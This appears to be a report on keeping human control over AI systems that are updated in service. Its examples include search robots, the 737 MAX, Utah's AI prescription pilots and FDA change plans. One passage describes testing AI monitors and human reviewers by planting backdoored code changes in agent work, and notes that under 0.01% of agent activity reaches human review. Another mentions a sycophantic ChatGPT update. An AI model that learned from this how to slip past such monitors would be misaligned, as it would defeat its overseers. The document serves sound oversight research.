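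The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS malfunctioned on the same aircraft. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the switches, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the switches, so the next crew did not know about the remedy. All 189 people on their flight died. Another 157 died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash less than five months later.

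Poor information was one of several causes. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. The investigators also wrote in their report, as quoted by The Independent, that the lack of information about MCAS "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems". MCAS was public knowledge by the time of the Ethiopian crash, so telling people about a change is evidently not always enough. The software still relied on a single sensor, and the pilots still had very little time.

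### When there is no release date

OpenAI and Boeing each released a particular version on a particular date. A machine that learns in use may never have such a release. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, distinguishes three ways of updating a system. In *conventional* updating, developers fix problems occasionally. *Dynamic* updating adds constant monitoring, but the updates are still separate. In *continuous* updating, new data keep feeding back into the system, so it keeps changing.

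Never updating a system isn't safe either, because the conditions it works in can change. A hospital's diagnostic system can get worse when a wealthier population moves into the area and changes the mix of patients, or when new record-keeping software alters the data the system receives.

Small daily changes can also add up. Suppose the victim detector learns every night and keeps 99.5% of the previous day's correct answers. If it never regains the ones it loses, after 100 nights it keeps only 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, of the correct answers it gave at approval, even though each nightly check would have shown a loss of only 0.5%. A real detector would regain some answers, as Xu and Wu found when they compared two successive upgrades with a direct one. The team should therefore store the approved version and compare the current one with it, as well as with yesterday's.

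Continuous learning can also make copies of the same machine behave differently. In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters identical findings at two hospitals and gets different diagnoses, because each copy has learned from local patients. A further problem, which Hatherley calls *update opacity*, is that even an expert may be unable to explain why the current version answers the same input differently from an earlier one. The doctor then has to weigh the machine's current answer against its earlier one as well as against their own judgement.

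People change their minds too, and medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. Hatherley replies to this objection that a colleague can answer questions about the change, and that one machine may affect millions of decisions. The reply is strongest for systems in wide use. A colleague's explanation can also be a rationalisation, so people and machines differ here in degree.

### Who is responsible for what a machine has learned?

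Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. With conventional software, the manufacturer determines the rules and the operator can learn them. A learning machine keeps changing its rules after it leaves the factory, in situations the manufacturer never saw. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict what it will do, so blaming either would be unfair. Society must give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007 and concluded that using them would be unethical.

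Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that such a gap is not inevitable, because people decide whether to accept machines that nobody fully understands. On this view, an engineer who cannot predict a machine can still be responsible for releasing it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is similar, since it requires someone to have understood the machine's abilities and their own responsibility beforehand. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that no special gap exists, because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

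Also in 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps, concerning who deserves blame, who can explain what happened, who must answer to the public, and who has a duty to prevent harm. A law that makes the owner pay for any damage would compensate the victims but leave all four gaps partly open.

Suppose the search robot misses a child after 90 nights of learning. Matthias is right that the operator, and perhaps the developer, could not have foreseen this particular error. But somebody decided to let the detector learn every night without testing it against the approved version. That person could have known the risk and can fairly be held responsible for the decision. If the team had tested the detector carefully and still not found the error, there may be nobody to blame, as with some accidents that involve no learning machine.

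Update opacity makes the tracing reply harder to rely on, because after 90 changes there may be no one left who understands what the detector can do. A fixed program can have the same problem. The 737 MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing that it depended on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted too slowly. Others at Boeing did know, and the software had learned nothing, so this was a failure to share knowledge, not the gap Matthias described.

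### Five remedies compared

The remedies differ in who can use them and in what they would do for the team with the 100 images.

| Remedy | Who can use it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible training | The developer | The new detector keeps the day images right, so the operator's habits still work |
| Change notes tied to users' habits | The developer, if it knows what users check | The operator starts to check the day images that are now at risk |
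| Trial running beside the old version | Anyone with access to both versions | The team finds the 10 new errors before it depends on the new detector |
| Retraining the operator | The team | The operator practises recognising the new errors |
| Rollback | Anyone who still controls the old version | The team returns to 100, if the operator has not yet adapted |

Compatible training requires the least from users, but customers can't do it themselves. Most existing methods need the old model as a reference, and *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) notes that, for search systems, outsiders often have no access to it. Developers also need to know which answers are correct. For example, Hatherley points out that medicine has no universally agreed definition of sepsis, so nobody can say for certain which correct answers a new version has lost. Compatibility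 can also be the wrong priority. If a less compatible detector would find many more victims, it may be worth teaching operators new habits.

A change note that only reports average accuracy would not have helped the search operator. Hatherley doubts that even detailed "update cards" are useful in individual decisions, and nobody could keep them up to date for a system that changes every other day. Showing people examples seems to work better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected a software agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, most participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep.

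When an update had made the agent worse overall, people chose correctly only 42.0% of the time if they saw the versions on the board they had just corrected, compared with 72.7% if they saw them on the board where the versions' scores differed most. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, so asking users whether a change note was helpful would not show which kind works.

The researchers could find the most revealing board because they knew the right way to score the agent, which developers often do not know. They also did not consider people's habits. A note for the search operator could do so by using examples from the images this operator usually accepts unchecked. It might show three people whom the new detector missed next to sunlit windows and mention that the operator opened hardly any daytime images last month.

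In a trial run, the new detector processes the same images as the old one, but the team still acts on the old one's results. In the example, the two would disagree on 30 images, 20 that only the new detector gets right and 10 that only the old one gets right. A person would need to check only those 30 to find every new error. Rare errors take longer to appear. If one image in 1,000 triggers a new error, the team needs about 3,000 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

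Testing an updated language model also takes repeated runs. When Xu and Wu drew a single answer from each version, only 43% of the reliable regressions showed up as a change from right to wrong, and only about half of all such changes were reliable regressions. A trial run also can't show how the operator will respond to the new version, and it can't fully test a robot that chooses its own route, because the robot can take only one route at a time.

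A team could also keep the old version for cases where the new one is likely to fail. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs of these failures in small open models. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to an answer helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. No single sign worked for every task or update. They demonstrated the idea of sending risky cases back to the old model, but the signs they used require access to a model's internal workings, which vendors of closed models do not provide.

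Bansal and colleagues regard retraining people after a major release as a complement to compatible training, but they list several limits. Updates may come too often for busy experts, a single update can change many cases, and developers often cannot summarise the change in terms that people understand. A trial run would help with the last problem by giving the operator real examples to practise on.

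Rollback is quickest if someone has prepared for it. OpenAI first reduced the sycophancy by changing ChatGPT's standing instructions late on a Sunday. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A customer cannot roll back if the vendor has retired the old model. Rollback also cannot undo decisions that people made while the update was in place.

A late rollback can do more harm than the update did. Suppose the search operator has spent two months with the new detector and now checks the doubtful day images but trusts it at night. If the manufacturer restores the old detector, the operator misses its 20 night errors and the team scores 80, lower than at any point before. For this operator, the rollback is another incompatible update and needs the same warning and practice as the first.

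## Measuring whether control still holds

A search team needs to check whether its operator still controls the robot after an update, a rollback or a year of practice. The orders, the stop button and the approval document may look the same as they did on the first day, so the evidence has to come from how the operator and the robot perform.

### Three measures of control

In their 2023 chapter, van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures for comparing team designs in the laboratory. A team could also use these measures to compare its current results with its earlier ones.

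**Experienced control** is how much control people feel they have, which researchers can ask about in questionnaires and interviews. **Moral ability** is whether the decision-maker has enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well and to understand the moral side of the decision. For real-time control, the display must give the operator enough information, and for prior control, the person must be able to predict accurately enough what the machine will encounter. **Values evaluation** checks whether the team's behaviour matches its human members' moral values. Nobody can observe those values directly, so van Diggelen and colleagues suggest asking team members afterwards whether they found the team's decisions ethically appropriate.

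Experienced control is the easiest of the three to measure and probably the least reliable sign of a slow decline. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than people with a meaningful choice, so people can sense when they have no real options. But in the repeated Dutch triage task, ratings of control were about the same in all three arrangements, even though adherence to the ethical guidelines differed between them. An operator whose attention has faded over six months may therefore feel as much in control as before.

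Asking the operator about values afterward has a similar weakness, because the answers may reflect a preference for corridors over bedrooms that the operator gradually picked up from the robot. The team should therefore compare the answers with the priorities it wrote down at approval.

Testers can measure moral ability more directly. During an exercise, they can pause the robot and ask the operator where it is, who else is in the building, and what the robot will do if it loses the signal. The answers are either right or wrong, and they cover several of NATO's six dimensions.

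### What eight soldiers reported

Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers try out a human-robot team in virtual reality. The scenario included robots within and beyond the soldiers' sight, a house search, the sorting of victims by urgency, and a lost network connection. As mentioned earlier, the soldiers complained about approving too many actions and losing control when the robot was out of sight. They also found it hard to tell whether a robot in front of them was their own or the enemy's. Based on these complaints, the researchers required the next design to limit communication and make the soldiers more aware of where the robot was and what it was doing. They suggested more prior control to keep the workload down.

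A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop on the values at stake. One wanted care to come before speed in every case. Others pointed out that the robot's camera is 70 centimetres above the ground and may miss a victim whom a standing person would notice. This affects the operator's moral ability, because an operator who relies on the camera has the same blind spot.

The exercise found problems early in the design, as intended. But the chapter reports what the soldiers said, not how many of the robot's mistakes they caught or how quickly they stepped in. It also describes only one session, with an imagined future robot. To learn whether control had weakened, the researchers would have to bring the same soldiers back after they had worked with a real robot for months.

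### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only when four conditions hold. The last two columns of the table apply these conditions to the search team.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could weaken | A way to check |
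|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects | An update delays the stop command while the robot is climbing | Press stop in every mode after each update |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The robot sends one picture instead of four | Ask factual questions during a pause |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Shifts become long and uneventful | Compare errors caught early and late in a shift |
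| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce risk, while giving other interests their due | Every override now requires a written justification | Hold confidential interviews, and compare overrides before and after the new rule |

The condition on causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as pressing a stop button that doesn't work or speaking up in a workplace where nobody acts on what the overseer says. The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

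The condition on intentions catches failures that a test of time and knowledge would miss. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after an override may let a wrong output pass, even when they have the knowledge and means to stop it, if they think they could not explain their objection well.

Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that it also depends on whether errors are detectable. If none of the robot's sensors reach the space behind a wardrobe, even an attentive operator can't see from the pictures that someone is lying there.

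### Why override rates mislead

Software can easily log how often an operator steps in, but on its own this count is very weak evidence about control. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues, 2018) lists this "intervention frequency" among the measures that researchers use, and found no agreed set of measures for such teams.

Suppose the operator reviews 200 of the robot's decisions in month one and overrides 24. The robot makes 20 errors, and the operator catches 18. In month six the operator overrides only 6 of 200 decisions, and 5 of those overrides are correct. The table shows two situations that would produce these overrides.

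| | Month one | Month six, robot has improved | Month six, robot has not improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 24 | 6 | 6 |
| Robot's errors | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 18 (90%) | 5 (100%) | 5 (25%) |
| Errors missed | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Correct decisions overridden | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Overrides alone don't show whether an operator still has control. Suppose a robot makes 20 errors in 200 decisions, and the operator overrides 24 decisions, 18 of them correctly. In the next 200 decisions, the operator makes only 6 overrides, 5 of them correct. If the robot made 5 errors this time, the operator caught them all and control is intact. If it made 20 again, the operator caught only a quarter. In both cases, the override rate falls from 12% to 3% and the share of correct overrides rises from 75% to 83%, so a manager who looked only at the overrides would conclude that the operator had become more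 accurate.

A team cannot count the robot's errors from the log, because an error that nobody caught looks the same there as a correct decision. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the same problem on a factory floor. A worker who no longer looks up when a robot approaches may be sensibly used to it or may have become complacent, and only the worker's response to something unusual would reveal which. To find out, the team must create unusual cases or look for them.

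### Planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that a tester inserts into the machine's output to see whether the operator notices. For example, the tester might label a recorded heat image of a room with a person in it "no victim" and mix it in with other images. An operator who still catches 90% of errors, as in month one, should catch about 18 of 20 planted errors, and one who now catches only a quarter should catch about 5. Twenty are enough to distinguish these two cases, because if the operator caught 5, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, but not 90%. Detecting a drop from 90% to 80% would take many more planted errors.

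Planted errors become more useful as the machine improves, because real errors become rarer. In the favourable version of month six, the operator caught all five real errors, but with so few cases the true catch rate could still be as low as 48%. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) recommends planting errors where real ones are too rare to test people with. Nuclear reactor staff face simulated abnormal events when they requalify, and software engineers plant faults in programs to check whether their tests catch them.

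The paper also insists on counting false alarms, because an operator who rejects everything would catch every planted error. It combines both counts in a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct decisions overridden)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling errors from correct decisions. The operator's d′ is about 3.1 in month one and about 1.9 in the unfavourable version of month six. If the operator had only become more reluctant to step in, with d′ still at 3.1, they would have caught about 72% of the errors. They caught 25%, so they have also become worse at recognising errors. The estimate is rough because it depends on a single needless override. The distinction matters because a reluctant operator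 may need a change in the rules, while one who no longer recognises errors needs practice or better pictures.

If software also checks the robot's output, the team should test the operator with and without that software, because the combined result can be good even when the operator alone would miss many errors. In a calculated example from the same paper, reviewers detect 91.1% of errors with their automated checker and 50.0% without it, at the same false-alarm rate.

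*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes testing AI monitors and human reviewers together by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across everything a company's AI agents do, and counting how many get past both. The test includes work that no person looks at, which is nearly all of it. According to the paper, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper also proposes measuring the time from the agent's action to the monitor's alert, from the alert to the human review, and from the review to the repair. These times matter because the operator of a search robot could catch as many errors as last year and still have lost control if the operator now catches them only after the robot has left the building.

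Planted errors have several limits:

- They test only the kinds of error that the tester thought of. A team that plants people next to radiators will not learn that a new detector misses people next to sunlit windows.
- Operators may recognise the test. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) warns that people use AI differently when they know that someone is logging what they do. An operator who spots the test shows what they can do when alert, not what they usually do, so failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it.
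- They take attention away from real cases. Planting a false report during a live rescue would be irresponsible, so a search team has to use recorded missions or exercises.
- They can distort trust. An operator who takes the planted errors for real ones will think the robot is worse than it is, so the tester should reveal them after each round.

Testers can make planted errors harder to recognize as tests by using images from the robot's own camera and planting the errors rarely and at irregular intervals. They can also compare the percentages of planted and real errors that the operator catches. A much higher percentage for planted errors suggests that they are easier to catch, or that the operator can tell them from real ones.

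### Independent audits

The team needs an audit to count the real errors. The auditor draws a random sample of the decisions the operator accepted and works out the right answers without seeing what the robot or the operator concluded. In month six, the operator accepted 194 decisions. If 15 of them are missed errors, a sample of 50 will contain about four on average, with a less than 1% chance of containing none. If the robot has improved and the operator missed nothing, the sample will contain no errors. The operator can't recognise this test because the auditor examines ordinary work after it is finished.

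*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies doing such an audit should record, for each piece of AI-generated research work, whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, which defects turned up and when, and how serious they were. A search team with a similar log could see whether the people it missed were mainly in rooms that nobody had checked or in rooms that the operator had looked at and approved. Defects may rise because the machine is making more errors or because people are catching fewer. Planted errors help separate these explanations because the tester knows exactly how many there were.

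An audit is reliable only if the auditor can find out what was true. Someone may have to search the rooms again, because an auditor who looks at the same smoky picture may make the same mistake as the operator. Results can also arrive weeks after the errors, and rare errors require large samples. An audit shows that an error got through, but not whether the operator had enough time to stop it.

It also matters that the person checking whether control still holds is independent. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, such as when a manager who must hire the best candidate also has to watch for unfairness in the software that ranks applicants. Likewise, a team leader judged on search speed has a reason not to check carefully for missed rooms.

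### Unannounced takeover drills

A takeover drill tests whether the operator can still take control of the robot safely. Even an operator who catches every false report may be unable to steer the robot down a broken staircase. The tester makes the robot stop or hand over control without warning, then records how long the operator takes to notice, understand, decide and act, and whether the result was safe. The team can compare the total time with the time budget it assumed at approval. In the earlier example of the blocked door, the operator needed 18 seconds. If they need 25 seconds a year later, the same alert no longer gives them enough time.

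Teams can learn more by also announcing some drills in advance. If the operator takes 15 seconds to take over when expecting the handover and 25 when not, they still have the skill, and not being ready adds about 10 seconds. If they take 25 seconds either way, they probably need practice at the controls. Similarly, testing reviewers without their automated checker shows how well they could still judge if the checker failed.

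A sudden handover can itself cause an accident, so handover drills should take place in a training building or a simulator, with a second person ready to step in. Operators can recognise a drill more easily in these settings. The surprise also wears off, because colleagues warn each other and everyone pays more attention for a while after a drill. Operators should know that drills will take place, but not when. Since a team can run only a few drills per person each year, one slow response is weak evidence, and results from several operators or several years are more reliable. Drills also tend to use obvious failures, such as a robot that stops moving. If a robot kept walking with a slightly wrong map, the error would be harder to notice and the robot would be harder to take over.

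### Following teams through an update

These tests can show that control has weakened, but not why. The operator may have lost practice, the machine may have changed, or the buildings may have become more difficult. Researchers have to follow the same teams over time to separate these causes.

Suppose 20 search teams take part for a year. In the first month, researchers measure a **baseline** for each team, including the share of planted errors caught, false alarms, takeover times, and how well the operators do without the robot. They **repeat the measurements** every month or two with new cases of similar difficulty, because operators would otherwise learn the test. In month six, half of the teams, chosen at random, receive **an update**. The others keep the old version until month nine and serve as a **comparison group** until then. The results might look like this:

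| Share of planted errors caught | Month five | Month seven | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams with the update | 84% | 60% | −24 points |
| Teams without it | 85% | 80% | −5 points |

The teams without the update also lost 5 points, perhaps through habit or a hard season. If the updated teams would have lost those 5 points anyway, the update accounts for the other 19 points of their 24-point drop. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have attributed the whole drop to the update.

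They also need to keep measuring. In the experiment with the AI called Marvin, people's results settled again once they had learned the new pattern of errors. A single test in month seven could therefore make the damage look permanent, and one in month twelve could miss the weeks when the team was most likely to overlook someone.

To measure loss of skill, the study would need a third group that never uses the robot. Researchers also have to track who leaves. If the operators who trust the robot least resign by month eight, average trust will rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

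*Out of sync* (2026) reports a smaller study of this kind, in which 17 student teams each worked with the same AI teammate in five weekly sessions. How helpful students found the AI depended on what it did in that session, not on their earlier beliefs about AI. The paper argues that a single early test can mislead, because an AI teammate that seems useless at the start may become most helpful towards the end. For human control, the opposite mistake is more dangerous, because control can weaken after a team passes its test in the first week.

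Moghaddam and Alipour describe what a benchmark for long-term teamwork would need. The same partners should work together repeatedly. Researchers should track how appropriately people rely on the machine over the whole period, and compare each session with what the better of the two partners could do alone. Because that comparison measures performance, a team could pass it even if its human member had only nominal control, so a study of control has to score error detection and takeovers separately.

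Researchers also have to choose what kind of study to run. According to *Long-term Measurements*, controlled trials are best for establishing causes, field studies are closest to real use, and simulated users let researchers study risks that have not yet appeared in practice. Simulation seems least suited to studying fading attention, because its programmers would have to decide in advance how attention fades.

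### Short studies and single-use testbeds

Few existing studies follow teams for long enough. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, only 11 observed people and AI for more than one episode, and 23 gave neither side a chance to adapt. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also criticizes short laboratory studies and notes that loss of skill and changes in trust may only emerge after months or years. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies. Those studies most often examined performance, followed by trust, and the review also calls for research that follows teams over time in real settings.

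The experimental teams are also simple. Hughes and Habli found that 34 of 54 experiments paired one human with one AI, and that the most common set-up was a game that the team tried to win. Some papers did not specify how long the team was supposed to exist, so Hughes and Habli inferred this from whether people would do such a task once or regularly in real life. A team they class as "long term" may therefore have worked together only briefly.

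These reviews probably overlap, and their search methods missed some longer studies. Hughes and Habli, for instance, included only papers with "human-AI team" or a similar phrase in the title or keywords. The four-week driving trials and the three-year colonoscopy study described earlier are about people working with machines over time, but they are not described in those terms. Better evidence on change may therefore exist in medicine and transport than in research labelled as teaming.

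Another obstacle is that researchers rarely use the same testbed, the simulated task and environment in which a team works. Michigan Engineering's *A common language to describe and assess human-agent teams* (2025) describes an analysis of 103 testbeds from 235 studies. More than half involved one human and one agent, only eight had several of both, and the way the teams worked stayed the same over time. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review by some of the same researchers, in which the testbeds ranged from flat grids to virtual reality and most had been used in only one or two studies. If operators catch fewer errors in one study than in another, the second testbed may simply have been easier.

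Verhagen and colleagues want shared testbeds with interchangeable parts. Two existing testbeds allow some adjustment. In a firefighting game, researchers can set how much the robot decides and how it explains itself, and in a simulated warehouse they can set the robot's accuracy to 100% or 70%. Neither was built to study updates to the robot, but a researcher could let people work with the reliable warehouse robot for several weeks, switch it to 70% without telling them, and count how many errors they miss before they start checking again.

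## Rules for changing a system or its authority in service

Once a team has measured its control, someone has to decide whether the team may continue and how much authority the machine should have. *Staged autonomy* gives a machine more authority in steps, each conditional on evidence from the one before. Other rules determine which changes after an approval need a new one.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

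In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an appointment. As ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) explains, the AI works from photographs of the face and medical data, and can choose only from preapproved treatments. It does not cover severe acne or prescribe tablets. The physician's part shrinks in three stages:

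| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews every case afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Reviews a regular sample of prescriptions |

Published accounts differ on the details. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's plan, under which two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. In the third stage, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, as well as every case with a side effect or a referral to a human. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers about 500 more patients, which would bring the total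 to about 600.

Nolla can move to the next stage only if the AI and the physicians agree in 95% of cases, there are no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes stricter targets for the company Legion, which needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000. A lower target for acne creams is reasonable because a wrong cream usually does less harm than a wrong psychiatric drug.

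### What an error-free stage proves

Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 cases. The AI could still have an error rate above zero and have been lucky. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the answer is close to 3/n.

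| Cases without an error | Error rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 600 | 0.5% |

An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

The first row of the table matters because an overall figure can hide poor performance on some cases. Suppose only 10 of the first 100 patients have very dark skin, on which redness is harder to see. Even if the AI makes no errors on those 10, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as 26%. Utah's first prescription pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, partly addresses this problem. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the pilot counts the first 250 reviewed renewals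 separately for each class of drug. The pilot includes 192 drugs, so a single count of 250 would have averaged little more than one case per drug.

The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that physicians notice every error. If they notice only half of the errors and find none in 100 cases, the error rate could still be about 6%.

### Agreement is not accuracy

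Nolla's stages allow some errors. With a 95% target, physicians may disagree with the AI on 5 of the first 100 cases, and the true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%. An AI with a true rate of 8% would have an 18% chance of meeting the target by luck, and one with a true rate of 4% would have a 21% chance of missing it. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations before the pilot, so the target is slightly below the AI's earlier result.

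A less attentive physician also makes the target easier to reach. Suppose the AI gets 8 of the 100 prescriptions wrong. A physician who notices all eight errors records 92% agreement, and the AI stays in the first stage. A physician who notices only four of them records 96%, and the AI moves on. Two physicians who each notice half of the errors, independently of each other, would together notice six on average, which gives 94%. The number of physicians therefore affects the measured agreement. Physicians could also choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice, and the state could plant a few errors to find out how many they notice.

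The requirement of no serious adverse events has a different weakness. In the first stage, physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches a patient, so an absence of harm is evidence about the AI and the physicians together. Because the second stage removes that prior check, the first-stage result that best predicts how it will go is what the AI proposed before physicians corrected it.

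A dispute over the Doctronic pilot was partly about this point. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that patients who get refills without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state found that the system was operating safely and pointed out that physicians were overseeing the current phase. Their oversight was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it is weak evidence that a phase with less oversight would be safe.

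The early results also came from Doctronic's own physicians, though Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state has begun an independent review. A state official told KSL that members of the licensing board helped develop the Nolla pilot.

### What a sample can detect

In Nolla's third stage, physicians review only some of the prescriptions. Suppose the AI issues 300 a month and a physician reviews 30 chosen at random. If the error rate rises to 10%, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 96%. If it rises to only 2%, the chance is 45%, and the physician would need to review 149 cases, about five months' worth, to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A small random sample would therefore probably reveal a sudden collapse within a month, but could miss a slow decline for several months.

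Reviewing every side effect helps only with errors that cause a visible reaction. A patient who gets a useless cream may stop using the app. KSL reports that patients have weekly check-ins and that those who do not improve go to a clinician, which should catch some of these cases.

### What an update does to the evidence

Evidence from each stage applies only to the version that produced it. Suppose Nolla replaces its model after 300 patients without an error. The old version's error rate was plausibly no higher than 1%, but the new version has no record yet. If the new version makes no errors on the next 200 patients, its error rate is plausibly no higher than 1.5%. Counting all 500 patients would wrongly lower that limit to 0.6%.

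After each update, the company could run the new version on the 300 stored cases rather than wastefully collect all the evidence again. If the new version chooses the same treatment in 290 of them, a physician has to judge only the 10 that changed. This test restores much of the evidence about the machine, provided the developers did not train the new version on those cases. It restores less of the evidence about the team, because the physician's habits still fit the old version.

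It also matters who has to approve an update. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires written approval for any amendment to the company's proposal, which includes its safety protocol. Whether a new model counts as an amendment depends on how precisely the proposal describes the old one. If the proposal names the model version, changing the version would count.

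### When authority should return to people

Nolla's published targets are for moving to a later stage, but a staged system also needs criteria for returning to an earlier one. The table lists some possible criteria for the acne pilot.

| What happens | What it puts in doubt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A patient comes to serious harm | Possibly the whole system | Physicians approve every prescription until they know the cause |
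| Disagreement in the sample rises sharply | The AI's accuracy | Physicians review every case again |
| The company installs a new model | Evidence from the old version | Physicians approve the kinds of case in which the versions differ |
| The pilot adds younger patients or new drugs | Whether earlier results apply | The new group starts at the first stage |
| Physicians miss planted errors | The agreement figures | The AI gets no further authority until reviewing improves |
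| No physician is available to take over | The fallback | The AI stops issuing new prescriptions |

The team should fix these limits in advance. With 30 cases a month and a true disagreement rate of 5%, five or more disagreements would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of months, so five could be the limit for returning to full review. The team should also require less evidence to move back than to move forward, because an unnecessary return takes some physician time, while a late one can harm patients.

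A return to closer human control is only possible if enough people are available. If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and each review takes five minutes, reviewing a 10% sample takes about 8 hours a month and full review about 83. A company with only enough staff for the sample can't switch to full review immediately. If it treats acne, it can stop taking new patients while it catches up. The search robot's team can't ask trapped people to wait, so it has to keep trained operators in reserve.

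The Doctronic agreement gives the state strong but blunt powers. The company must report each month how many requests its AI accepted and denied, and how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand a plan, and if the plan is inadequate, the agreement ends. Either side can also end it at any time. Under the agreement, Utah does not enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against the company (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026), so the company would have reason to comply. Individual cases can return to people without the state using these powers. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the board that the AI must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for one.

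### Planned changes to medical devices

Utah can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves several questions of federal law open, including whether the system is a medical device that needs review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

Since the end of 2022, US law has let medical device manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes so that the FDA can approve them together with the device. The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and revised it in August 2025. A plan has three parts: a description of modifications, which lists the intended changes; a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version; and an impact assessment, which compares the benefits and risks.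 Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. Other changes need a new application if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

For the acne AI, a plan might allow retraining on new photographs if accuracy does not fall for any skin tone. It could not turn the AI into a skin cancer detector. The plan must also specify whether all users get the same update or the software adapts to each site. This matters because two hospitals' copies of a system can become different over time.

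Under these plans, manufacturers mostly test the machine. They check the new version's performance on test data against agreed limits and tell users what has changed. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published a principle of good practice that developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not the model in isolation. But the guidance does not generally require manufacturers to try each update with doctors who are used to the old version.

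### The EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or sorts emergency patients. Four of its provisions concern systems that change.

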